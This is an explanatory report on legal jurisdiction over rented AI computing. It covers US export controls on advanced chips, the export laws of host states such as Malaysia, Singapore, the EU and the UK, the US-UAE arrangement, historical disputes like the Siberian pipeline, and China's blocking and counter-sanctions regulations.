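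In the same analysis, CSET said the EAR provided a legal basis for controlling cloud services only through US persons. BIS has since found another basis by regulating the chips that providers buy, and this also applies to a Singaporean company with no American staff. For large clusters abroad, the chips' origin now gives the United States more control than the provider's nationality does. Nationality is still the better basis when the machines are already in the United States, when the cluster is below the threshold, or when an American company provides the service using chips that are not subject to the EAR.

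## What can the state that hosts the data centre require?

The host state can regulate a data centre more directly than any other state, because the building, the machines and the people who maintain them are on its territory. Few host states have used this power to control who rents the machines. The export laws of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Singapore and Malaysia cover exports of chips and technology, but generally do not require a licence to rent computing power to foreigners. Some host states have agreed to much stricter conditions set by the United States, usually to get chips.

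### Power over the building

In the running example, Malaysian officials could search the data centre, seize the 1,000 chips or order the staff to hand over records. They would have to follow Malaysia's law and treaties but would not need another government's consent. American agents could enter the building only with Malaysia's permission.

US investigators depend on host states for physical evidence. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the local office of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based data centre company, as part of an FBI-requested inquiry into the whereabouts of Nvidia chips. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that they found unused server racks without processors, which suggested that the chips had never been installed there. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

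Inspectors who search a building can see what hardware it holds but learn much less about who uses it. The operator of the Malaysian building may know only that a Singaporean company owns the servers, while that company keeps its contracts and login records in Singapore. Malaysia would then need Singapore's help to identify the customer, and Singapore would need Malaysia's to count the chips. Governments do not always get such help. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*).

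Without relying on export law, a host state can attach conditions to a building permit, an electricity connection or a tax break, or require every cloud provider to identify its customers. These powers work even if nothing crosses a border, and they can apply equally to American, Chinese and local providers. The main deterrent is the risk that a provider that dislikes the conditions will build in a neighbouring country. This risk is large for Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

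### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's main export control law for dual-use items is Regulation 2021/821. It defines exports to include goods that leave the EU's customs territory, as well as software or technology sent electronically to a destination outside the EU or made available electronically to people there. A company that ships AI servers from Germany to Malaysia needs a licence if the servers are on the EU's control list. An unlisted server can also need one if it may be meant for certain weapons or military uses. The EU's list is separate from the US list, so a BIS classification does not determine whether a server needs a licence under EU law.

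The EU's definition of export includes "making available" and is therefore probably broader than the one BIS applied to online software in 2014. Suppose a provider in Frankfurt stores listed chip-design software on its server and gives an engineer in China an account from which she can download it. On a natural reading, the provider has exported the software even if she never downloads it. It is less clear whether there is an export if she can only run the program through a browser. An authority could conclude that the software is available to her because she can use it, which is reportedly Japan's approach. It could also decide that she receives only the output, so the software itself has not been made available.

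Renting out bare machines does not fit the definition. If the Frankfurt provider rents 1,000 H100s to the Shanghai company, the chips stay in Germany, and a chip is neither software nor technology. The provider might still be exporting any listed software or technical information it supplies with the machines.

The regulation also controls technical assistance related to listed items, including maintenance, advice and other technical services. An authority might argue that running a cluster for a foreign missile programme qualifies. But this control depends on a link to certain weapons or military uses, so it would do little to restrict an ordinary commercial customer. The EU's reported ban on computing services for Russia, which is a sanction, is much more direct.

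National authorities issue the licences, and their guidance on cloud services mostly concerns files that customers store. Germany's export control office reportedly treats uploading listed technology to a server outside the EU as an export. It also reportedly considers technology to be available to a person abroad once that person has access rights, even if they never open the file. A company should check the current guidance in the member state where it operates.

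When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation, and it has its own Export Control Order 2008. The 2009 regulation also counts making software or technology available electronically as an export. The newer EU regulation applies in Northern Ireland, so data centres in Belfast and London come under different texts with similar definitions.

British guidance reportedly gives more weight to where the sender and the intended recipient are than to where the server is, provided the data is secure. A British company could then securely store chip designs on a server in Malaysia for its staff in London without exporting them, but letting an engineer in Malaysia open the files would be an export. The UK has further controls on technology and assistance for weapons of mass destruction, but no general licence requirement for renting out computers.

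### Singapore

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits for exporting and transhipping listed goods, and for some goods in transit. It also covers listed technology that someone sends abroad electronically or puts on a server where a person in another country can access it. Unlisted items may require a permit if the exporter knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction.

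A Singaporean provider that lets a foreign engineer read listed chip designs on its server may therefore need a permit. Merely renting the engineer the server's processors does not transfer technology. If the chips are in Malaysia and never pass through Singapore, as in the running example, the provider also exports no goods from Singapore.

### Malaysia's permit for AI chips

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit, with immediate effect. The announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), cites section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 as the legal basis. This "catch-all" provision can cover items that are not on Malaysia's control list.

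The legal text is narrower in one respect. Under MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), a company must notify the ministry at least 30 days before shipping the chips if it knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will use them in a "restricted activity". A restricted activity is supporting weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them, or taking part in transactions with people who do so. The directive is also broader, because its description of the chips does not mention US origin. Baker McKenzie points out both differences in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* and questions how closely Malaysia would examine a shipment to a Chinese technology company for ordinary AI work.

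The ministry's instructions to exporters are broader still. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells them to submit an assessment form if a chip meets the technical thresholds, or if they cannot tell whether it does, whether or not they suspect a weapons link. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. A cautious exporter would submit the form for every shipment. An exporter facing prosecution, however, would probably argue that it had to notify the ministry only if it knew of or reasonably suspected such a link.

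Malaysia took most of its technical thresholds from the US rules, including the main one, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 for chips. The controls also cover shipments through Malaysia's free trade zones and computers containing such chips. A company that breaks the notification rule faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit if it did so knowingly and up to 10 million if it did not. The lower penalty is presumably for companies that should have been suspicious.

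The directive does not cover renting. On the assessment form, the exporter must choose export, transit or transhipment, and none of these describes a customer in China logging in to a server in Johor. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act can separately cover listed technology sent abroad electronically, but renting out bare machines does not involve sending any.

| Host | Chips leaving | Technology sent abroad | Computing rented to foreigners |
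|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Listed items, and others for certain weapons or military uses | Yes, if listed, including online access | No general control, but a reported sanctions ban for Russia |
| United Kingdom | Listed items, and others for certain weapons or military uses | Yes, if listed, including online access | No general control |
| Singapore | Listed items, and others linked to weapons of mass destruction | Yes, if listed, including access from abroad | No general control |
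| Malaysia | Listed items, and advanced AI chips under the 2025 directive | Yes, if listed | No general control |

### How Malaysia and Singapore answered the remote access rule

Malaysia had begun to notice this gap by 12 November 2026, four days before the United States announced its rule. That day, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If the company had bought chips for use in its own data centres, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Speedmatrix had reportedly been running Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. Even if that was true, the chips had not left Malaysia, so under Malaysian law nobody had exported them.

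Johari said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (Reuters, 2026). Developers would have to disclose who operates a facility, where it is and how many graphics processors they are bringing in. This would help officials notice if chips disappeared, but they would not learn who was renting the chips unless they also required a list of customers.

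Malaysia is also preparing a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill, which the government expects to put before the cabinet in 2027. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026), the bill aims to manage energy and water use and ensure that investment benefits the local economy. It is unclear whether the government will add the chip disclosures to this bill or write a separate law.

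After the US announcement, Johari said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply with the American rules. He also asked Washington for clarification, particularly on licensing and services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysia would inform all 117 approved data centre projects of the requirements once the United States had officially communicated them. By then, Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit after all, as AsiaOne reported, although Johari said he had received no evidence of illegal reexports by data centre tenants.

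On 24 November, Malaysia went further with a plan to advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies that BIS had just added to the Entity List. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) identifies Megaspeed and Speedmatrix among them. The advice covers more kinds of business than the US listing, which restricts supplying these companies with items subject to the EAR. A landlord who only rents out floor space does not obviously supply any such items. But the Malaysian measure is advice, so ignoring it does not in itself break Malaysian law.

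Singapore was more guarded than Malaysia and did not tell operators to follow the US rule. Hours after the US announcement, two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with US authorities. They also wanted to arrange "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean companies. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, repeated this the next day and said there was still a strong basis for cooperation with Washington, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia publicly disputed the United States' right to make the rule.

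### Whose law do they enforce?

Both countries enforce their own law, not US export law as such. In February 2025, Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export measures, although it would enforce multilateral ones. In their November statement, the ministries said that Singapore does not condone companies using their links to the country to violate foreign laws, but they promised action only against those who "flout our laws". Teo likewise said that Singapore would investigate and hold to account companies that break other countries' rules "if they also violate our laws", as quoted in *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026).

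Singapore's criminal law can still support US controls indirectly. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. Suppliers ask buyers about this partly because of US export law, but deceiving the supplier is a crime under Singaporean law. A fraud charge requires deception, so if the Singaporean provider in the running example truthfully told its supplier that a Chinese-owned customer would rent the chips, it might violate US law without committing fraud in Singapore.

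Malaysia's directive has a closer connection to US law. An application for a Malaysian permit must include a reexport licence from the chips' country of origin, though the exporter guideline requires this only "if applicable". If BIS refuses a licence that the shipment needs, the exporter may be unable to complete its Malaysian application. The offence still falls under Malaysian law, and Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), cites its own Act and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction, as the grounds for the control.

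The difference affects who can punish a provider and for what. If the Singaporean provider rents all 1,000 chips to the Shanghai company's subsidiary without the necessary US licence, BIS can seek a penalty. Malaysia and Singapore could each punish the provider only for breaking their own law, such as through an undeclared shipment or a false statement to officials.

### How US conditions enter with consent

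A US licence can create duties that the host state's law does not. The buyer accepts the licence conditions to get the chips, and BIS can refuse further shipments if the buyer breaches those conditions. A company can agree to screen its customers or send reports to Washington without involving its government, but on-site checks by US officials also need the host state's permission, because a company cannot authorise official US inspections on another state's territory.

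The validated end-user programme for data centres combined both kinds of consent. BIS created it in October 2024 to let approved data centres receive many shipments without a separate licence for each. The original rule, the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), required an operator to describe its security and how much computing power its various uses required. The operator also had to list current and potential customers unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented this. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments then reviewed the application.

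Approval could come with limits on the computing power available to "entities or countries of concern". Approved operators also had to accept on-site reviews by US officials and report every six months on which chips they held, how they were using them and who their customers were. They could move chips between their own approved sites but needed separate permission to transfer them to another company.

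The host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. BIS also said that an interested company's "national government" would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments. The host and national governments are the same for a Malaysian company in Malaysia, but not for the Singaporean provider in the running example. In its explanation of the rule, BIS did not say whether assurances from Malaysia alone would be enough in that case. Malaysia would be the more useful partner for inspections, while Singapore has power over the company.

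The AI Diffusion Rule split this programme into universal and national versions in January 2025. Because BIS rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, a provider should check the current text of section 748.15 before planning to use the programme.

The United States has also negotiated directly with Gulf governments. In November 2025, it signed an AI partnership with Saudi Arabia, and the Commerce Department authorised Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. BIS has since given the UAE a more permanent arrangement, which the law firm Morgan Lewis expects to become the template for other partners in the Gulf and elsewhere.

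### The arrangement with the United Arab Emirates

The arrangement began with a framework that the two governments announced in May 2025. The framework provides for a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, 2025). If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1 gigawatt could run roughly 700,000 of them, more than 900 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

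G42 is to build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce has said that the computing power is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and that the United States and the UAE will work together to check customers' identities. Organisations in the UAE that receive the technology must follow what the country's ambassador calls a "Regulated Technology Environment". *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* describes regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments.

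The UAE also made promises as a state. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that, according to the White House, the UAE committed to align its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The investment promise has little to do with preventing diversion, but BIS mentioned the investment commitments again when it announced the new chip rules in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

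BIS wrote the arrangement into the EAR with effect from 10 July 2026. It moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which generally receives favourable treatment. On its own, this would have ended the enforcement of the licence requirement for advanced chips going to most buyers there. BIS therefore kept a special requirement for the UAE and exempted only shipments where the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list and its conditions appear in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

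| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
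| MGX, an investment company | No | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | May ask BIS for approval |

BIS explained that G42 and Core42 will have to apply to stay on the list if they have not "become U.S. companies" by their expiry date. This condition makes the provider's nationality relevant to an arrangement about the data centre's site. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. It might mean incorporating in the United States, moving the headquarters there or selling a controlling share to Americans, each of which would give the United States a different degree of control.

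If the condition that all end users must have approval also covered cloud customers, G42 could not rent its machines to an ordinary hospital or bank without getting that customer approved too. BIS probably uses "end user" to mean the company that receives and operates the chips, since a public cloud would otherwise be nearly impossible to run. This reading also fits BIS's earlier treatment of cloud computing as a service.

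Approval does not remove the controls in part 744 of the EAR, which now include the remote access rule. G42 may receive chips without the UAE-specific licence, but a supplier that knows the data centre will serve Chinese-owned customers above that rule's threshold still needs a licence. The November rule also changed other parts of the chip controls, so a supplier should check whether the July exemption still applies in the same form.

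A company that wants to join the list must ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS considers US security and foreign policy interests, including the company's compliance record. The UAE government has no formal vote in this procedure, even when the applicant is an Emirati company that wants to put chips in Abu Dhabi.

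BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to watch for diversion. The officer's presence depends on the UAE's consent. If the UAE withdrew that consent, BIS could take companies off the list and stop new shipments, but it would need the UAE's help to inspect or recover the chips already there.

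## What happens when two states' laws collide?

When two states' laws conflict, neither automatically overrides the other, and a provider may have to break one to obey the other. International law limits how far a state may extend its export rules abroad, but the limits are vague and rarely come before a court. As of 5 December 2026, the conflict over the remote access rule was still mostly potential. China had condemned the rule and already had laws that could forbid companies to follow it, but it did not appear to have used them for that purpose.

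### Can a chip have a nationality?

The oldest objection to controls based on origin is that goods and technology have no nationality. The European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, made this argument against the United States in 1982. Voetelink agrees that an object cannot have a personality, so the nationality principle cannot support a US claim over a chip. In the running example, US law restricts the managers of a Singaporean provider because the chip was designed in California, although they had no part in designing it.

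Lawyers also disagree about whether a state needs a connection to conduct abroad before it can regulate it. According to Voetelink, the state must have a genuine connection under one of the accepted principles. But in the 1927 *Lotus* case, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to apply their laws abroad unless a rule prohibited it. In practice, governments usually argue about the connection anyway, so the United States needs a better one than the chip's origin.

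The United States could base its jurisdiction on effects at home. Under the American version of the effects doctrine, foreign conduct must have a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on the regulating state. The doctrine comes from antitrust law, where a cartel abroad fixes prices and American buyers pay more. Rented computing involves more steps between the conduct and the harm. The Shanghai company's subsidiary trains a model in Malaysia, someone sends the weights to China, the Chinese armed forces adapt the model, and American security eventually suffers. Each step is possible, but the effect is hard to describe as direct.

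The protective principle, which concerns threats to a state's security, is a stronger basis. Voetelink thinks it can generally justify the foreign direct product rules, though he is uneasy about the details. International law has no closed list of vital interests, and a state that judges its own security can define it too broadly. Voetelink calls Chinese AI development "a far cry" from the usual examples, espionage and counterfeiting. He finds the US position on China conceivable, partly because of Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion, but he wants the United States to explain better how each new rule protects its security.

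Voetelink wrote in 2023, before BIS claimed worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips. Security seems a poor reason to regulate an H100 shipped from Taiwan to a German hospital, although BIS could answer that such a shipment normally needs no licence. The remote access rule is easier to defend in one respect, since it depends on particular customers and exempts recommender systems. But its threshold is low, and a court that took the protective principle seriously would want to know why the rule treats a Chinese-owned retailer much like a Chinese-owned defence contractor.

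Some defenders of US controls rely instead on consent. Before June 1982, the foreign direct product rule covered goods made with certain American technical data if the foreign importer had to give a written assurance about where the data and its products would go. A modern buyer may likewise accept US licence conditions to get chips. But consent binds only the company that gave it, and the current rules also bind later owners, who made no promise. In 1982 the European Communities raised a more basic objection, that a government which systematically encourages such promises is using private contracts to get around the limits on its jurisdiction.

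Other governments' reactions matter too, because customary international law depends partly on what states do and accept. Voetelink warns that the lack of criticism of the newer US rules can easily look like acquiescence. Malaysia's instruction to data centre operators to comply with the November rule supports the American case, although a government may do this only because it wants the chips. China's protest makes it hard to argue that states generally accept the rule.

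### The Fruehauf case

In December 1964 Fruehauf-France, about two-thirds owned by the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit, agreed to supply 60 trailers to the French truck maker Berliet. Berliet planned to resell them to China, which was under a US embargo. The US Treasury ordered the American parent to stop the sale, and the parent told its subsidiary to cancel. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract, and the subsidiary faced a claim for more than 5 million francs in damages, nearly three times the contract's value.

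The French directors were a minority on the board, so they went to court. In *Fruehauf v. Massardy* (1965), the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract. The court based its decision on the company's interests, because breaking the contract could ruin the business and put more than 600 people out of work. It did not decide whether the United States could regulate a French subsidiary. The Treasury then dropped the matter because the parent no longer controlled the company.

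A judge in Malaysia or France might also appoint an administrator if an American parent told its local cloud subsidiary to cut off a Chinese customer. But Fruehauf-France only had to deliver its trailers once, whereas an administrator running a data centre would keep needing software updates, spare parts and perhaps the parent's engineers in Seattle. The US government could forbid the parent to supply any of these. The case also concerns control through ownership, so it would be little help to the Singaporean provider, which has no American parent.

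### The Siberian pipeline

The 1982 dispute over a Siberian gas pipeline is the closest precedent for US claims over foreign-made chips. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, the United States restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended the restrictions to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to more foreign-made equipment based on American technical data. European companies already had contracts to supply equipment for the pipeline.

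On 12 August the European Communities sent Washington a diplomatic note with detailed legal comments. They concluded that no generally accepted principle of jurisdiction supported the measures. They argued that having an American parent did not make a European subsidiary American, and said they knew of no rule that let a state control people abroad through the goods or technology they held. They also rejected the effects argument. They easily rejected the protective principle, because the United States had justified the controls by its foreign policy, not by national security. Voetelink suggests that BIS may have learned from this, since it has cited national security for every recent amendment to the foreign direct product rules.

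Britain forbade several companies to comply with the US controls, and France ordered Dresser-France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to ship its compressors. Dresser-France obeyed the French government, which could send officials to its factory, and shipped them. The United States then cut the company off from American goods and technology.

President Reagan lifted the pipeline controls on 13 November 1982, after the allies reached an agreement on trade with the Soviet Union. No international court ruled on the legal question, so the European comments are good evidence of what those governments believed the law to be, but of little else. The politics have also changed since 1982, when some of America's main allies were ordering companies to defy it. None of the five countries singled out in the November 2026 rule is known to have given such an order.

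### The Sensor judgment

A Dutch court addressed the question of jurisdiction in 1982, after a customer sued. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company ultimately owned by an American one, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones to the French company Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles. Geophones detect ground vibrations and help in the search for oil. The buyer meant them for the Soviet Union, and Sensor said the US embargo prevented it from delivering.

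The president of the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver the goods, with a daily penalty if it did not. He found that Dutch law governed the contract, then considered whether to give effect to the American rule anyway. The nationality principle did not support the rule, because Sensor was incorporated in the Netherlands and was therefore a Dutch company. The protective principle did not support it either, because the embargo had foreign policy aims. On the effects principle, he could not see how a non-American company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union would directly harm the United States on its own territory.

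*Sensor* would matter most to a provider that a customer sues for breach of contract. Suppose English law governs the contract in the running example, and the Singaporean provider cuts off the Shanghai company's subsidiary because of the remote access rule. English courts generally will not enforce an obligation that is illegal in the place where a party must perform it. Here that place is probably Malaysia, whose law does not forbid the rental, so the US rule alone might not excuse the provider unless the contract has a clause that does. EU courts apply a similar test under the Rome I Regulation on contracts, though the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nikiforidis* (2016) that they may still take another state's law into account as a fact.

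The judgment applies less well to jurisdiction over the chips themselves, because the geophones were not American goods, while an H100 is the product of American technology and BIS controls it on national security grounds. The judgment was also a first-instance decision in summary proceedings, and it does not bind courts in Singapore or Malaysia.

### China's claims over foreign-made goods

China opposes American export controls that apply abroad but has written similar ones into its own law. Its Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets the authorities pursue people and organisations outside China who break the country's export rules and endanger its security. The law also lets China retaliate in kind if another country abuses export controls against it.

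More specifically, the dual-use regulations of December 2024 allow the Ministry of Commerce to control transfers by foreign companies of certain Chinese goods, of foreign products containing them, and of foreign products made with certain Chinese technology. The last two controls resemble the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules. AEB's *Extraterritorial applications in export controls* argues that Chinese export control law is not extraterritorial, because it usually works by requiring the foreign buyer to promise in an end-use certificate not to reexport the goods. This fairly describes an ordinary Chinese licence, which is another case of control by consent, but not the power in the 2024 regulations, which requires no such promise.

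China moved to use that power on a large scale in October 2025. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes the new rules as the first to cover products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. A listed foreign-made product would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1 percent of its value, compared with the usual 25 percent under the American de minimis rule. China also planned to decide case by case on rare earths for making advanced logic chips, such as the H100.

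After talks with the United States, China suspended these rules in November 2025 for one year. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, the Ministry of Commerce extended it to 10 January 2027 without giving other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Separate controls on seven other rare earths, dating from April 2025, remain in force. The suspended rules will return automatically unless China acts, so a company planning shipments after 10 January should check the ministry's latest announcement.

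These controls would not require the Singaporean provider to get a Chinese licence to rent out its machines. But they could make the machines harder to replace, because chip and server factories depend on Chinese materials. In this dispute, China has more control over the start of the supply chain than over finished AI chips.

### Chinese laws against obeying foreign laws

China has another set of laws aimed at companies that comply with foreign restrictions. The main blocking law, the Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021), covers foreign laws that wrongly restrict normal business between Chinese citizens or companies and a third country. A US ban on selling American chips directly to Shanghai would not obviously qualify, because no third country is involved. The remote access rule fits much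 better, since it restricts a Chinese company's business with a Singaporean provider in Malaysia.

Under the blocking rules, a Chinese company that meets such a restriction must report it to the ministry within 30 days. A group of government departments then considers whether the foreign law violates international law and how it affects China's interests. If the group finds the law unjustified, the ministry can issue an order forbidding people to recognise, carry out or comply with it. A Chinese company can apply for an exemption, and the ministry must decide within 30 days. A company that obeys the foreign law without an exemption may have to compensate any Chinese person it harms. The government may support Chinese companies that suffer heavy losses from following the order.

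The ministry issued its first order under these rules on 2 May 2026, more than five years after adopting them. The order concerned US sanctions on five Chinese refineries accused of trading in Iranian oil. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), it binds Chinese people and companies, the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, and foreigners in China. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* notes that the rules provide for fines without specifying amounts. It also mentions media reports that President Trump considered lifting the sanctions after visiting China in May, so such orders may help in negotiations even if few companies change their behaviour.

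According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, foreign banks, insurers and shipping companies often stop dealing with companies under such sanctions because they could otherwise lose access to the American financial system. A cloud provider has a similar reason to obey BIS, which can cut off its supply of chips.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader and can apply even when no third country is involved. If a foreign state takes discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, China can list people and organisations that helped to make or carry out those measures, even indirectly. It can extend the penalties to their close relatives and senior managers, and to organisations they control. The 2025 implementing provisions clarify that China can freeze property including bank deposits, shares, intellectual property and unpaid bills.

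This law also forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign measures and lets Chinese victims sue. Unlike the blocking rules, its ban applies without a prior order against a particular foreign law. A Chinese customer might therefore already argue that a provider broke the law by refusing service under the remote access rule, which singles out companies by the location of their headquarters. Chinese courts have little experience with such claims. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* cites a September 2025 report in which a court in Nanjing identified the country's first civil case of this type.

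### The regulations of April 2026

In April 2026 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, added two regulations with higher legal standing than the ministry's blocking rules. Decree 835, published in English by Xinhua as *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), puts the Ministry of Justice in charge of identifying improper foreign measures. One test is whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it regulates. Voetelink asks a similar question, but under the decree a Chinese ministry answers it. China also claims in the decree a right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection to China. Where two states claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, the decree suggests treaties or diplomacy.

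Once the ministry has identified a measure as improper, nobody may carry it out or help others do so. The ban appears to cover foreigners, but only Chinese citizens and organisations can apply for a waiver, as Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) points out. The Singaporean provider could not apply itself, but any subsidiary it had in Shanghai could.

China can put foreign companies that help carry out such measures on a "Malicious Entity List". The penalties include fines, asset freezes and bans on doing business with Chinese parties, and they can also apply to companies that a listed company controls. For a provider with many Chinese customers, this could cost far more than losing the one customer above the US threshold.

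By late August 2026, the Ministry of Justice had used Decree 835 twice, both times against EU investigations into foreign subsidies. The cases concerned Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the online retailer JD.com. The JD.com finding appears to have been aimed at the EU's requests for information about the company's business inside China. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* explains that the finding was not an attempt to stop the investigation itself. The ministry had not publicly listed a malicious entity or issued an order against a particular company.

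These cases suggest a less obvious way for China to obstruct the remote access rule. BIS expects providers to investigate who owns or controls their customers, and much of that information is in China. If the ministry objected to such inquiries, the Shanghai company might be unable to answer the provider's questions legally. The provider would still have a US duty to investigate but no lawful way to get the facts. To be safe, it might refuse the customer, in which case China would have protected the information but caused its own company to be denied the service.

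The other regulation, Decree 834, protects supply chains. It lets the government investigate foreigners who interrupt normal transactions with Chinese companies or discriminate against them. Debevoise thinks China could use this power to retaliate against companies that refuse to sell to Chinese customers because of foreign export controls. The decree also restricts gathering information about supply chains. Ordinary questions to a customer are probably safe, but the firm advises companies to word them carefully. Debevoise also stresses that China has used its older countermeasures fairly rarely, which makes the practical risk hard to judge.

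### China's response to the remote access rule

China responded on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced the rule. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson accused the United States of interfering in "normal trade and cooperation between Chinese enterprises and those of other countries" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The wording is close to the test in the 2021 blocking rules, which may or may not be deliberate. The spokesperson asked for talks and said China would take countermeasures if the United States went ahead. The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions “typical economic coercion”*, 2026).

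The rule took effect two days later, the day President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The meeting was friendly but left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

China's next known step on export controls was conciliatory. On 24 November it extended another suspension, which allows exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in semiconductors and weapons. The suspension now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China kept its ban on exporting dual-use goods to American military users. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of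 dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

As of 5 December, China does not appear to have announced a countermeasure aimed at the remote access rule, but a provider should check the ministries' announcements before relying on this. The threat of one is credible because in August, after a series of American restrictions on Chinese telecoms and other technology, China put six US entities on its countermeasure list, tightened controls on drone exports to the United States and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers (China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026)).

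Timing may explain China's restraint. The wider trade truce is due to end in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). China's suspension of the October 2025 rules and the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule both end on 10 January. Providers that already serve Chinese-owned customers above the threshold have until 17 February to get a US licence. China can therefore wait to see how BIS treats those applications and meanwhile use the threat of a blocking order in the trade talks.

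### The EU blocking statute

The EU also forbids companies to comply with some American laws, but US chip controls are not among them. Its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, dates from 1996, when the United States penalised foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute applies only to foreign laws listed in its annex, which includes certain American measures on Cuba and Iran but not the EAR. The EU last made a major change to the list in August 2018, after the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions.

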